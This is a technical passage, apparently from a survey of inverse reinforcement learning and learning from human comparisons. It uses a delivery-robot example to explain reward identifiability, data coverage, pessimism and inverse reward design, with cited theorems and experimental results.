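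Knowing where the garden path leads removes the restriction. Proposition 8.2 covers the case in which the learner knows what follows the other action and this differs from what follows the expert's. Some rewards in the sub-feasible set then do give the other action a higher immediate reward. If the learner knows that the path crosses the flower beds and then reaches the customer, a penalty of $x$ for the beds only has to satisfy

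$$2 - x \le 1.$$

The true penalty of 7 is now allowed, but so is any other penalty of at least 1. Lazzati and colleagues assume that this knowledge comes from a second dataset with more varied behavior. That dataset doesn't have to include rewards. For a garden, a map showing where the path goes might be enough, though it wouldn't show how much the customer minds.

### Experts who sometimes take the second-best route

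So far the drivers have been perfectly consistent. The two alley trips don't fit that picture, because an optimal driver would use both routes only if they were equally good. A common alternative is the maximum-entropy model, which assumes that people choose better actions more often but not always:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}.$$

Here $Q$ includes a bonus for keeping later choices varied, in units that depend on how noisy the expert is. Taking logarithms turns the inequalities into equations:

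$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}.$$

This is a large gain because the learner can now infer how much better one action is than another. The drivers took the road 49 times as often as the alley, and the true difference in value is 0.3. So in this model, each 0.3 of extra value multiplies how often drivers take one route relative to the other by 49.

The gain is much smaller for actions that people almost never take. The garden is worth 6 less than the road, which is 20 times 0.3, so drivers would cut through it once in about $49^{20}$ trips, a number with 34 digits. The absence of garden trips from 100 logs fits a value of 0.5 just as well as a value of −5. At 95 percent confidence, it rules out only values above about 0.73. The model also doesn't help when drivers are unaware of an option. Drivers who knew of the bridge would use it on about 98 percent of trips, so the absence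 of bridge trips makes the learner more confident in its mistake.

Suppose the learner nevertheless had the exact probability of every action in every state. It still couldn't recover the reward. Rearranging the equations gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big],$$

and every choice of the function $V$ gives a different reward that produces the same behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterize all the rewards that lead to a given policy in this model. The differences between them are called shaping terms, and they move reward from one point in a trip to another. Adding 7 in the flower beds and subtracting 7 from the turn that leads there changes (+2, −7) into (−5, 0). The total is −5 either way, so a driver at the gate would behave identically.

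*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to more general state and action spaces. It finds that expert behavior determines the reward only up to shaping terms and arbitrary changes on whatever the expert has zero probability of visiting.

If $V$ is zero everywhere, the reward is $\log \pi(a|s)$, which restates how often the expert takes each action in each state. An optimizer that follows the same noisy model and uses this reward will reproduce the expert's choice probabilities in any town with the same states and actions, even if the roads connect differently and the old choices no longer make sense. The reward fits the data perfectly but doesn't capture why the drivers made their choices.

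### Why another result seems to need less data

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*. Their method first uses recorded transitions to learn a world model, which predicts the next state after each action. It then searches for a reward whose best noisy policy makes the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible. When computing that policy, it subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the world model is uncertain.

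They prove that the world model has to be accurate only on the state-action pairs that the expert visits, and they write that full coverage is unnecessary. The error in their objective is at most a constant times

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{E}}\big\|P(\cdot|s,a) - \hat P(\cdot|s,a)\big\|_1,$$

where $P$ gives the true probabilities of the next state, $\hat P$ gives the model's, and the average is over the expert's own occupancy $d^E$. An error about where the garden path leads has no weight in this average, because no driver goes there.

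The two results are compatible because they guarantee different things. Lazzati and colleagues ask which rewards are certain to make the expert optimal, whatever the unrecorded actions do. Zeng and colleagues guarantee that the learned reward explains the expert's choices almost as well as the best reward available to the method. If the expert fits the model and the reward is linear in known features, the resulting policy is close to the expert's in the states the expert visits. This second guarantee needs little coverage because it is about copying the expert.

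It doesn't guarantee that the learned reward for the garden is correct. Suppose that reward gives the garden trip 2 and the penalty for uncertainty is 3. The garden trip scores −1, so the policy takes the road and fits the drivers' behavior almost perfectly. But if another system optimizes the reward without the penalty, the garden trip scores 2 again, as with the reward fitted to customers' ratings.

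The experiments support the claim about performance. Zeng and colleagues used three simulated robots, 5,000 expert demonstrations and transition data of varying quality. With the data that covered expert behavior best, the learned policy earned about 95 percent of the expert's score on one robot, 92 percent on another and 78 percent on the third. On the second robot, the score fell to 63 percent when the transitions came from a mediocre policy alone, which was still higher than the 37 percent earned by copying the demonstrations directly.

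They also tested whether the learned reward could be reused by labeling transitions from a different dataset with it and training a new policy on those labels. The results were similar to learning directly from that dataset, which is good evidence that the reward contains more than a list of the expert's moves. But the robot and its physics stayed the same, and the new policy came from an offline method with its own penalty for uncertainty. The test shows transfer between datasets, which is easier than transfer to a new environment.

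### What transfer to a new environment requires

One reason to learn a reward instead of a policy is that the reward might still be useful when the surroundings change. The following three rewards all make the road the best choice at the original gate. Each assigns 1 to the road and 0.7 to the alley, and the bridge is still left out. The last two columns show what a robot would do in two new towns, one where the road is closed and one where the garden path is paved and has no flower beds.

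| Entering the garden | Crossing the flower beds | Certain from the logs alone? | Road closed | Path paved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −7 (true values) | No | Alley | Garden path |
| −5 | 0 | Yes | Alley | Road, which loses 1 |
| +2 | −1.2 | No | Garden, which loses 5.7 | Garden path |

The second reward fails because it penalizes the turn instead of the flowers. It would also let a robot cross flower beds that it reached from another direction. The third penalizes the flowers, but too little. This didn't matter at the original gate, where the garden only had to be worse than the road. Once the road is closed, the garden also has to be worse than the alley.

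Watching experts in more than one environment helps with both errors. If drivers in the town with the paved path use it, the second reward can't be right. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations for the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant, which adds the same amount to every step and so can't change the ranking of trips of equal length. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two environments are not different enough. If shaping the true reward can produce the same altered reward in both environments, the demonstrations fit the altered reward as well as the true one.

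*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turns this into a test. The reward is the same in both environments, so the two expressions for it must be equal for every state and action. This gives a system of linear equations in $2|S|$ unknowns, the value of each state in each environment. The experts' behavior determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of this system has rank $2|S|-1$, which leaves only the constant free. A designer who knows the transitions in both towns can check in advance whether a second set of drivers would be enough.

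These theorems assume exact knowledge of the experts' choice probabilities, even those with 33 zeros after the decimal point. For rare actions, real logs mostly give inequalities, which data from more towns tightens only gradually. For example, if drivers take the alley where the road is closed, the penalty for the flower beds must be at least 1.3. If the only alternative to the flower beds in a third town is a long detour worth −3, and drivers still take the detour, the penalty must be at least 5.

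How accurate the reward has to be depends on where the robot will use it. Lazzati and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that optimizing an estimated reward instead of the true one loses at most twice the sum of each step's largest reward error, taken over all state-action pairs, recorded or not. The bound doesn't depend on the transitions, so it also holds in any new town with the same states and actions. The bound is cautious because an error about the garden is harmless as long as the garden still ranks below some better route. A robot that moves to a town with only roads and alleys can manage with what the drivers' choices revealed about them.

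In a town where the alternatives might be arbitrarily bad, the robot needs to know that the penalty is 7, not just that it is at least 5. Drivers' choices could reveal this only in a place where every other route was worth about −5. Drivers there would be nearly indifferent, so some would drive through the flowers.

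## What must people be asked to compare?

Customers can judge simulated trips that no driver would make, so their comparisons can provide information that demonstrations leave out, but only if the questions include the right trips.

### What one comparison reveals

Most of the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trip $\tau$, the model gives the probability that a person prefers trip $\tau_1$ to trip $\tau_0$ as

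$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_0) = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Two equally good trips give a coin flip, and answers become more consistent as the gap grows. With a detour worth −3 added to the delivery example, the model predicts:

| Question | Difference in value | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| Road or alley? | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Bridge or road? | 0.3 | 0.57 |
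| Road or garden? | 6 | 0.998 |
| Detour or garden? | 2 | 0.88 |

The formula uses only differences in value. Adding 10 to the value of every trip changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can't show how good any trip is on its own. This does no harm when the robot only has to choose among trips. The larger problem is that each question gives information only about the trips in it. A million answers about the road and the alley would let us estimate the difference of 0.3 very precisely, but they would be equally consistent with a garden worth 2 and a garden worth −5.

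Pairs on which almost everyone makes the same choice are also less informative than they look. If 100 customers compare the road with the garden, there is a 78 percent chance that all of them choose the road. At 95 percent confidence, that result shows only that the garden is worse by at least 3.5. The question about the detour is more useful because people sometimes disagree about it. A hundred answers would typically measure the gap of 2 to within about 0.3, and no one would have to drive through the garden.

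Customers do have to see the whole trip. If the video leaves out the damage, the garden trip appears to be worth 2, and they would prefer it to the road 73 percent of the time.

### Which pairs connect the options

Knowing that the garden is 2 worse than the detour doesn't help much until the company also knows how the detour compares with the road. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe the requirement for a single situation as a graph in which each option is a point and each compared pair is a line. If the graph is connected, the answers determine the difference between any two options, including pairs that nobody compared directly. If it is in separate pieces, all the values in one piece can rise or fall by the same amount without changing how well they fit the answers. For example, if people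 compare only the road with the alley and the detour with the garden, the graph has two pieces, and asking them to compare the road with the detour joins the two.

A customer who ranks four trips provides six pairwise comparisons. OpenAI split rankings into pairs when it trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. Zhu and colleagues prove that the reward estimate from these pairs converges, although fitting the whole ranking at once uses the data more efficiently when there is a lot of it.

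Maximizing the best-fitting reward can be unsafe even when the graph is connected. Suppose the company asks about the road and the alley only once. The customer has a 43 percent chance of choosing the alley, and if so, the best-fitting reward puts the alley ahead by as much as the model allows. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which maximizing the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the learner has. A pessimistic learner's loss on the same problem shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons. If the company can still choose its questions, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose difference the earlier answers cover worst.

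### Planning against the worst reward that fits

Zhu and colleagues assumed that rewards are linear in known features. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed this restriction. They also allowed the reward to depend on the whole trip, so it doesn't have to be a sum over steps. Their dataset contains $N$ pairs of trips, where the first trip in each pair comes from a distribution $\mu_0$ and the second from $\mu_1$.

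The method first finds the reward that makes the recorded answers most likely. It then keeps every candidate reward whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the best one. This collection is the confidence set $\mathcal R$, and with high probability it contains the true reward. Finally, the method chooses the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal R}\Big( J(\pi; r) - \mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big),$$

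where $J(\pi;r)$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under $r$, and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distribution of trips under a reference policy. In other words, it scores each policy by its advantage over the reference under whichever plausible reward makes that advantage smallest.

The reference is necessary because comparisons leave the overall level of the reward open. Suppose customers have compared only the road and the alley, and their answers put the road ahead by between 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose also that every trip must be worth between −5 and 1.3. With the road as the reference, the worst cases are:

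| Route | Lowest possible value | Lowest possible value relative to the road |
|---|---|---|
| Road | −4.8 | 0 |
| Alley | −5 | −0.4 |
| Bridge | −5 | −6.3 |
| Garden | −5 | −6.3 |

The robot takes the road in either case. But the middle column guarantees only that its choice is at most 5.8 worse than the road, because the worst reward lowers the values of the road and the alley together. Subtracting the reference prevents this and guarantees that the choice is no worse than the road.

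To measure coverage, write $\Delta_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)$ for the error that a candidate reward $r$ makes about the difference between two trips, which is the true difference minus the one that $r$ gives. The coverage coefficient of a target policy $\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}$ is

$$C_r = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r}\ \frac{\mathbb E_{\tau^0\sim\pi_{\mathrm{tar}},\,\tau^1\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\Delta_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\tau^0\sim\mu_0,\,\tau^1\sim\mu_1}\big[\Delta_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

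The numerator is how far $r$ underrates the target relative to the reference. The denominator is how wrong $r$ is on the kinds of pairs that people compared. If the target is the bridge and nobody has compared it with anything, a reward can underrate the bridge and still be right about every recorded pair, which makes the denominator zero and the coefficient infinite. If the target is the road, errors about the bridge and the garden don't affect the coefficient.

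The main theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{c\, C_r^2\, \kappa^2 \log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal N$ measures how many meaningfully different rewards the learner considers. The factor $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over the possible differences in value. It is large when some trips are so much better than others that people's answers are nearly certain.

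The bound has the same form as the single-policy bounds for data with rewards. The coefficient is zero when the reference is the target itself, so using the policy that produced the data as the reference guarantees a result at least as good as that policy. Zhan and colleagues first assume that the learner knows where every action leads. If it has to learn this from the data, the bound gains a second term, which needs only per-step coverage of the target.

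The factor $\kappa$ can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed. In the delivery example, trip values span a range of 6.3 and $\kappa$ is about 547. If all trip values were within 0.3 of each other, $\kappa$ would be about 4. Because the data requirement grows with $\kappa^2$, the bound on the number of comparisons is roughly 18,000 times as large for the wider range. This bound covers the worst case, so a real learner may need far fewer.

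The planning step is also hard to compute. In *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2026) make the method practical by replacing the confidence set with penalties for deviating from the best-fitting reward and world model. They say the data needs to cover only one good policy. However, their bound also includes the learned world model's prediction error in places that the algorithm's intermediate policies visit, so the data may have to cover more than that one policy.

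### Why whole trips can hide what each step is worth

The coefficient $C_r$ concerns whole trips. If the reference is $\mu_1$, its square is at most the trajectory coefficient

$$C_{\mathrm{tr}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}}(\tau)}{\mu_0(\tau)},$$

which compares how often the target policy and the data produce the same complete trip. The concentrability coefficient for data with rewards compares single steps, and the difference between the two can be enormous. Suppose a trip has ten junctions, and at each one the data contain the good turn half the time, independently of the other turns. The per-step coefficient is 2, but only one trip in $2^{10}$ = 1,024 makes all ten good turns, so the trajectory coefficient is 1,024. Zhan and colleagues state that a per-step coefficient of $C$ can go with a trajectory coefficient of $C^H$ in a task with $H$ steps. In the example they use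 to prove this, the gap is even larger, because the data never contain the complete good trip and its coefficient is infinite.

They then prove that this matters for learning, using a counterexample similar to the earlier one about fast and slow legs. A trip has two legs, and on each leg the driver takes the left or the right street. In world A both left streets are fast, and in world B both right streets are fast. A fast leg is worth 1 and a slow one 0. Half the drivers go left and then right, and the other half go right and then left.

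| Trip | Recorded? | Value in world A | Value in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Left, left | No | 2 | 0 |
| Right, right | No | 0 | 2 |

Someone who saw the reward of each leg would know after one trip which world this was. But customers who compare whole trips see two trips of equal value, so in both worlds they are equally likely to prefer either one, and more answers wouldn't help. The robot has to guess, and on average it earns 1 less than the best trip would, even though every turn on the best trip appears in half the records.

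Zhan and colleagues call this a separation between preference data and ordinary offline learning. Under per-step coverage with coefficient $C$, their lower bound on the worst-case loss is proportional to $\min\{C-1, 1\}$ and doesn't depend on the number of comparisons.

### When judgments of whole trips are enough

Two later papers reach a more hopeful conclusion. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare process supervision, where the data include a reward for every step, with outcome supervision, where each trip has only a total reward. They prove that per-step coverage is enough for both, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the length of the task. They extend this result to comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

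The results don't contradict each other, because Jia and colleagues assume that the data came from a Markov policy, which chooses each action based only on the current state. In the counterexample, drivers who went left first always go right next, which breaks this rule if the state at the junction is the same whichever way they came. If they chose the second street without regard to the first, all four trips would appear equally often. In world A, customers would then prefer left-left to left-right 73 percent of the time, and the learner could tell the worlds apart.

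The general proof uses the same idea. A learned reward might be too high on the first part of a trip and too low on the second, so that the errors cancel. But if the data reach the state in between often enough, and what happens next doesn't depend on how the trip began, other trips will combine those beginnings and endings differently, and the errors can't cancel in all of them. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the mean squared error in a trip's total reward under a new policy is at most $H^3 C$ times the error under the data's policy, where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ is the per-step coefficient. For 30 steps and $C=2$, this factor is 54,000, compared with a trajectory coefficient of up to about a billion. For ten steps it is 2,000, which is no improvement on the trajectory coefficient of 1,024.

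Human records may not satisfy the Markov assumption, because people often plan a whole trip in advance and their choice at a junction then depends on the plan. Adding the earlier turns to the state would make the policy Markov again, but going left after having gone left would then be an unrecorded action with an infinite coefficient. Jia and colleagues note that the same thing happens in language models that write one token, or piece of a word, at a time. The state contains all the earlier text, so per-step coverage amounts to trajectory coverage.

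Their simplest method also fits one reward and passes it to an ordinary offline algorithm. Like other methods without pessimism, it needs all-policy coverage. Single-policy coverage is enough only if the learner evaluates each policy pessimistically, with a reward chosen for that policy. A company that wants one reward to hand to other systems therefore can't rely on single-policy coverage.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how many trips the pessimistic approach needs. For a task of $H$ steps with one total reward per trip, a learner needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trips to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy when coverage is good, and no method can do better in general. The known minimum with a reward at every step is on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so a ten-step task needs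 about ten times as many trips when only the total is recorded. The number of comparisons needed depends on length and coverage in the same way, with additional constants for the noise in people's answers.

All of this depends on the total being a sum. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step does, such as a delivery with several legs. In their hard example, almost every recorded trip fails, and you can't tell from a failure which step went wrong. Getting within 1/8 of the best success rate takes at least $2^{H-2}$ trips, or about 262,000 for 20 steps, even though the per-step coefficient is at most 2. So if people reject a trip for any single mistake, it may be necessary to ask them where the mistake was.

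### Comparing good actions with bad ones

People can also compare single actions. The company might show a customer the depot gate and ask whether the robot should take the road or the garden path. For this kind of question, Zhan and colleagues assume that the answer depends on $Q^*$, the value of taking an action and then acting as well as possible:

$$P(a^1 \succ a^0 \mid s) = \sigma\big(Q^*(s,a^1) - Q^*(s,a^0)\big).$$

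Their method estimates how far each action falls short of the best one, then takes the action with the smallest estimated shortfall. It has no confidence set and no penalty for missing data. If nobody has asked about the garden, the learner can overestimate its value and go there, so the questions must be chosen to prevent this.

Zhan and colleagues bound the coverage coefficient for action pairs by a product of three factors:

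$$C_{\mathrm{act}} \le \sup_{s}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)} \;\cdot\; \sup_{s,a^0}\frac{\pi^*(a^0|s)}{\mu_0(a^0|s)} \;\cdot\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sup_{s,a^1}\frac{1}{\mu_1(a^1|s)}.$$

The full version also takes the maximum over time steps. The first factor is finite if the questions cover the states that the best policy $\pi^*$ visits. The second is finite if one side of the pairs includes the actions that this policy takes. The third is finite only if the other side gives every available action some probability. The comparisons therefore have to include good behavior alongside alternatives that good people would not choose.

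At the gate, suppose for now that the road is the best route, and that the company always puts it on one side. The third factor then depends on how the company picks the alternative:

| How the company picks the alternative | Third factor |
|---|---|
| Equally often from all four routes | 1 |
| The garden in 1 question out of 100, the others more often | 25 |
| From the drivers' own habits | infinite |

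This condition is sufficient for the guarantee, but Zhan and colleagues don't prove that it is necessary. They consider it mild because a data collector can choose which actions to show, even without choosing which situations arise. The condition also doesn't require questions about what to do in the flower beds, because the best policy never goes there. The guarantee also assumes that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare. If there is always a clear gap, the number of comparisons needed grows only as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$.

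Bad alternatives do make the statistics harder. Comparing actions helps keep $\kappa$ small because single actions usually differ in value much less than whole trips do. Disastrous actions are an exception. Including the garden in the questions brings back a value gap of 6 and a $\kappa$ of about 400.

The customer must also know what follows each action. A customer who thinks only about how fast the garden path is will give the wrong answer, and the model can't represent that mistake. Even correct answers don't show whether the customer objects to the turn or to the damage, so the estimated reward would fail on a paved path, like the reward that penalized the turn. Comparing actions works well for learning how to act in a known environment, but learning a reward for use elsewhere requires other comparisons.

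### When several agents act at once

With several agents, good behavior usually means a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow lane, and the records always show robot A going first while robot B waits. Whether this is an equilibrium depends on what would happen if B went too, or if A also waited, and the records contain neither case.

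Pessimism works for a single robot because the robot can avoid actions it knows too little about. It doesn't solve this problem for several agents, because whether they are in equilibrium depends on what would happen if one of them acted differently. If the learner assumes that every unrecorded change is bad, any convention in the data will look stable, even one that B would gain by breaking.

In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that preference data covering only an equilibrium are not enough to find one. The data are enough if they also cover every policy in which exactly one agent departs from the equilibrium, a condition called unilateral coverage. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) cite earlier results on games and describe unilateral coverage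 as both necessary and sufficient for meaningful guarantees.

For the two robots, the data must cover three of the four combinations of going and waiting. The fourth, in which A waits while B goes, would require both robots to change their actions. The reduction grows with the number of agents. Six agents with four actions each have 4,096 joint actions, but an equilibrium in which each agent always takes the same action has only 18 unilateral deviations.

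Wider coverage also helps when some of the data are wrong. Nika and colleagues let an attacker alter a fraction $\epsilon$ of the comparisons. The resulting error grows almost in proportion to $\epsilon$ if the data cover every direction in the space of features. Under unilateral coverage, they guarantee only that it grows no faster than $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Ignoring constants, altering 1 percent of the data adds an error of about 0.01 in the first case and at most about 0.1 in the second.

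*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) points out that the usual definition of unilateral coverage is circular. It requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\rho(x)\,\pi'(\mathbf a|x)}{\mu(x,\mathbf a)} \le C$$

for every situation $x$, joint action $\mathbf a$ and policy $\pi'$ in which one agent deviates from the equilibrium. Here $\rho$ is how often each situation arises, and $\mu$ is how often the data show each situation and joint action. Checking this requires knowing the equilibrium, which is what the learner is trying to find.

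Zhang and colleagues tested different mixtures of data in simulated games, using the Bradley–Terry model to generate the preferences. In Overcooked, where two agents prepare food together, the size of the dataset stayed the same while its makeup changed:

| Share of the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All expert play | 3 |
| Three quarters expert, one quarter random | 35 |
| Half expert, one quarter random, one quarter one weaker agent with an expert | 222 |
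| Equal parts of these three and of two weaker agents together | 239 |

The jump from 35 to 222 fits the theory, though scores within the middle two groups varied widely. The poor result for pure expert data probably also has a simpler cause. Two expert games are worth nearly the same, so comparing them gives little information about the reward, even with a single agent. In another game, where each agent has to guide the other to a target, replacing a quarter of the expert data with random play raised the score from −29 to −19, and adding weaker partners brought no further gain. In a game of tag that required precise movements, the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

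## Can caution make up for missing data?

Gaps in the data do harm only if the robot does something the data doesn't cover, so the company could forbid every route that has no records instead of finding out how bad it is to cross the garden. The argument for this is strong, because people who know a place have already learned to avoid most of its dangers. A system that stays within their record therefore avoids most of the harm without having learned what harm is. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this idea to learning from demonstrations by giving any action that never appears in the data the lowest possible value.

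### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that caution can work even when the rewards are wrong. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets of simulated robots with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1, then trained ordinary offline methods on the altered data. The table shows how a pessimistic method called ATAC scored on the true reward, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

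| Dataset | Policies behind the data | Direct copying | True rewards | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many different policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

The hopper is a one-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling. On the first dataset, training with each of the three wrong rewards produced a higher score than training with the true one. This happened because an episode ends when the hopper falls, and Li and colleagues had removed the falls themselves from the data with wrong rewards, so every remaining record shows a hopper that is still up. Falling therefore takes the robot outside the data, and a pessimistic learner avoids falling whatever the rewards are. Such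 a policy scores well because the score here is nearly proportional to how long the hopper stays up.

The policy trained on zero rewards did more than copy the data. It stayed up for almost all of the 1,000 steps, while the original policy averaged 457 and a direct copy lasted 541. It had learned to avoid states from which the data contain no way to continue.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves

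$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to never leaving the support of the data},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the dataset, right or wrong. Nobody writes this constraint into the algorithm. It arises because a pessimistic learner has to do well under every reward that agrees with the labels on recorded steps, and one of these subtracts a huge penalty for each unrecorded step.

The result is good if the data have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias. This means that any policy that stays in the support and does nearly as well as possible under $\tilde r$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy under the true reward $r$. They then prove that

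$$V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\hat\pi} \le \varepsilon + O(\iota),$$

where $\iota$ shrinks with more data and more pessimism, and also limits the chance of leaving the support. The data have to cover the best policy. If an optimal expert produced them, $\varepsilon$ is zero, because the only way to stay in the support is to do what the expert did. Mediocre data can also have a positive bias if the collectors stopped each attempt as soon as it went badly wrong.

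Leaving the bridge aside for now, the logs in the delivery example contain only the road and the alley. If the robot stays within those logs, a wrong reward can at worst send it through the alley, which loses 0.3.

The pessimism has to be strong enough, though. These are the lower bounds from the earlier penalty of $1/\sqrt n$ when the labels change:

| Labels | Road | Alley | Bridge or garden |
|---|---|---|---|
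| True | 0.90 | −0.01 | −1 |
| Zeros | −0.10 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Negated | −1.10 | −1.41 | −1 |

With negated labels, the robot takes unrecorded routes, because −1 is no longer the lowest score. Giving those routes −5 would keep it on the road. Li and colleagues tuned the strength of the pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of label, choosing whichever setting earned the most true reward. A company with a wrong reward can't make that comparison, so the experiments show what caution can do when it is well tuned. Some popular methods failed even with the tuning. On data from a mediocre two-legged walker, a method called CQL scored 81.4 with true rewards but only 2.0 when every reward was labeled zero.

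The other two rows of the first table cover data without the bias. Half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so staying in the data doesn't separate good running from bad, and all three wrong rewards did worse than copying. The varied hopper data include many ways to stay upright, but only some are fast. Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data can hurt when the reward is poor. The coverage theorems favor wider data because they assume correct rewards, but when the reward is wrong, wider data also give the learner more bad policies to choose from.

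A more direct test of safety used 16 simulated navigation tasks whose datasets mark unsafe steps. Li and colleagues deleted those steps and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialized method for each task, which also learned from the unsafe steps. But on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of roughly three to six.

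### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Caution can also apply to a reward that someone wrote by hand. Suppose the company's designers write the earlier straight-line reward, 0.05 for each minute saved, while thinking of towns without gardens. A robot that takes this reward literally in a town with a garden will drive over the flowers.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and only about the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behavior in those situations:

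$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb E\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big|\,\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the list of weights the designer wrote down, $w^*$ is the list the designer wants, and $\tilde M$ is the environment the designer had in mind. The features $\phi(\xi)$ describe a trip $\xi$, for example by its length and the ground it crosses, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot inverts this formula to get a probability for each possible $w^*$.

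The formula uses only behavior in $\tilde M$. If $\tilde M$ has no flower beds, a penalty of 0 for crossing them and a penalty of 7 explain the written reward equally well, so the robot stays as uncertain about flowers as it began. It then samples several lists of weights that fit and plans for the worst of them. If one of these has the penalty of 7, the garden's worst case is −5, so the robot stays out.

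This rule is less restrictive than keeping the robot to streets in the logs. The robot can use an unrecorded street made of familiar features, because no unfamiliar weight is attached to it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated maps. The designer's maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava, which the written reward did not penalize. A robot that took the reward literally could drive through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly went around it. This also worked when the robot had no "lava" feature and received only 50 numbers for each square. All methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, and could mistake lava for the target.

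Planning for the worst case needs a reference point here, as it did with comparisons. If the robot measures each route against staying at the depot, it will tend to stay there whenever it is unsure. Measuring routes against the average features of trips in the designer's environment makes it fall back on familiar behavior. This second reference point worked best in these tests, where the new maps resembled the old ones.

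The robot has to know which environment the designer considered. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the method assumes knowledge of the rewards the designer chose from and how a robot would behave under each. These assumptions can fail in the same way as the assumption that drivers knew about the bridge. If the robot wrongly believes that the designer tested the reward in towns with gardens, it will take the lack of a penalty for crushing flowers as evidence that the designer doesn't mind it.

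### Unknown is not the same as unwanted

Like the earlier lower-bound rule, all of these methods avoid the garden but also give up the bridge, because a lower bound doesn't distinguish an untried route from a terrible one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold" if it had never seen one.

This caution loses little on any one trip, but the losses add up. Without the bridge the robot loses 0.3 per trip, so 20 trips lose as much as one drive through the garden. If gardeners can replant the flowers, permanent caution eventually loses more than one mistake would. If the damage is irreversible or someone could die, this arithmetic doesn't justify taking the risk.

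A second problem arises when the logged data include a harmful action. Suppose one of the 100 logged trips had gone through the garden, and a customer rated it 2 after watching a clip that left out the damage. Its lower bound would be 2 − 1 = 1, compared with 0.90 for the road, so the cautious robot would drive through the garden every time. A robot that copied the drivers would do so on 1 percent of trips. Li and colleagues mention this case, in which an expert who occasionally does something very bad can be safe to imitate on average, but the support of the data includes the bad action.

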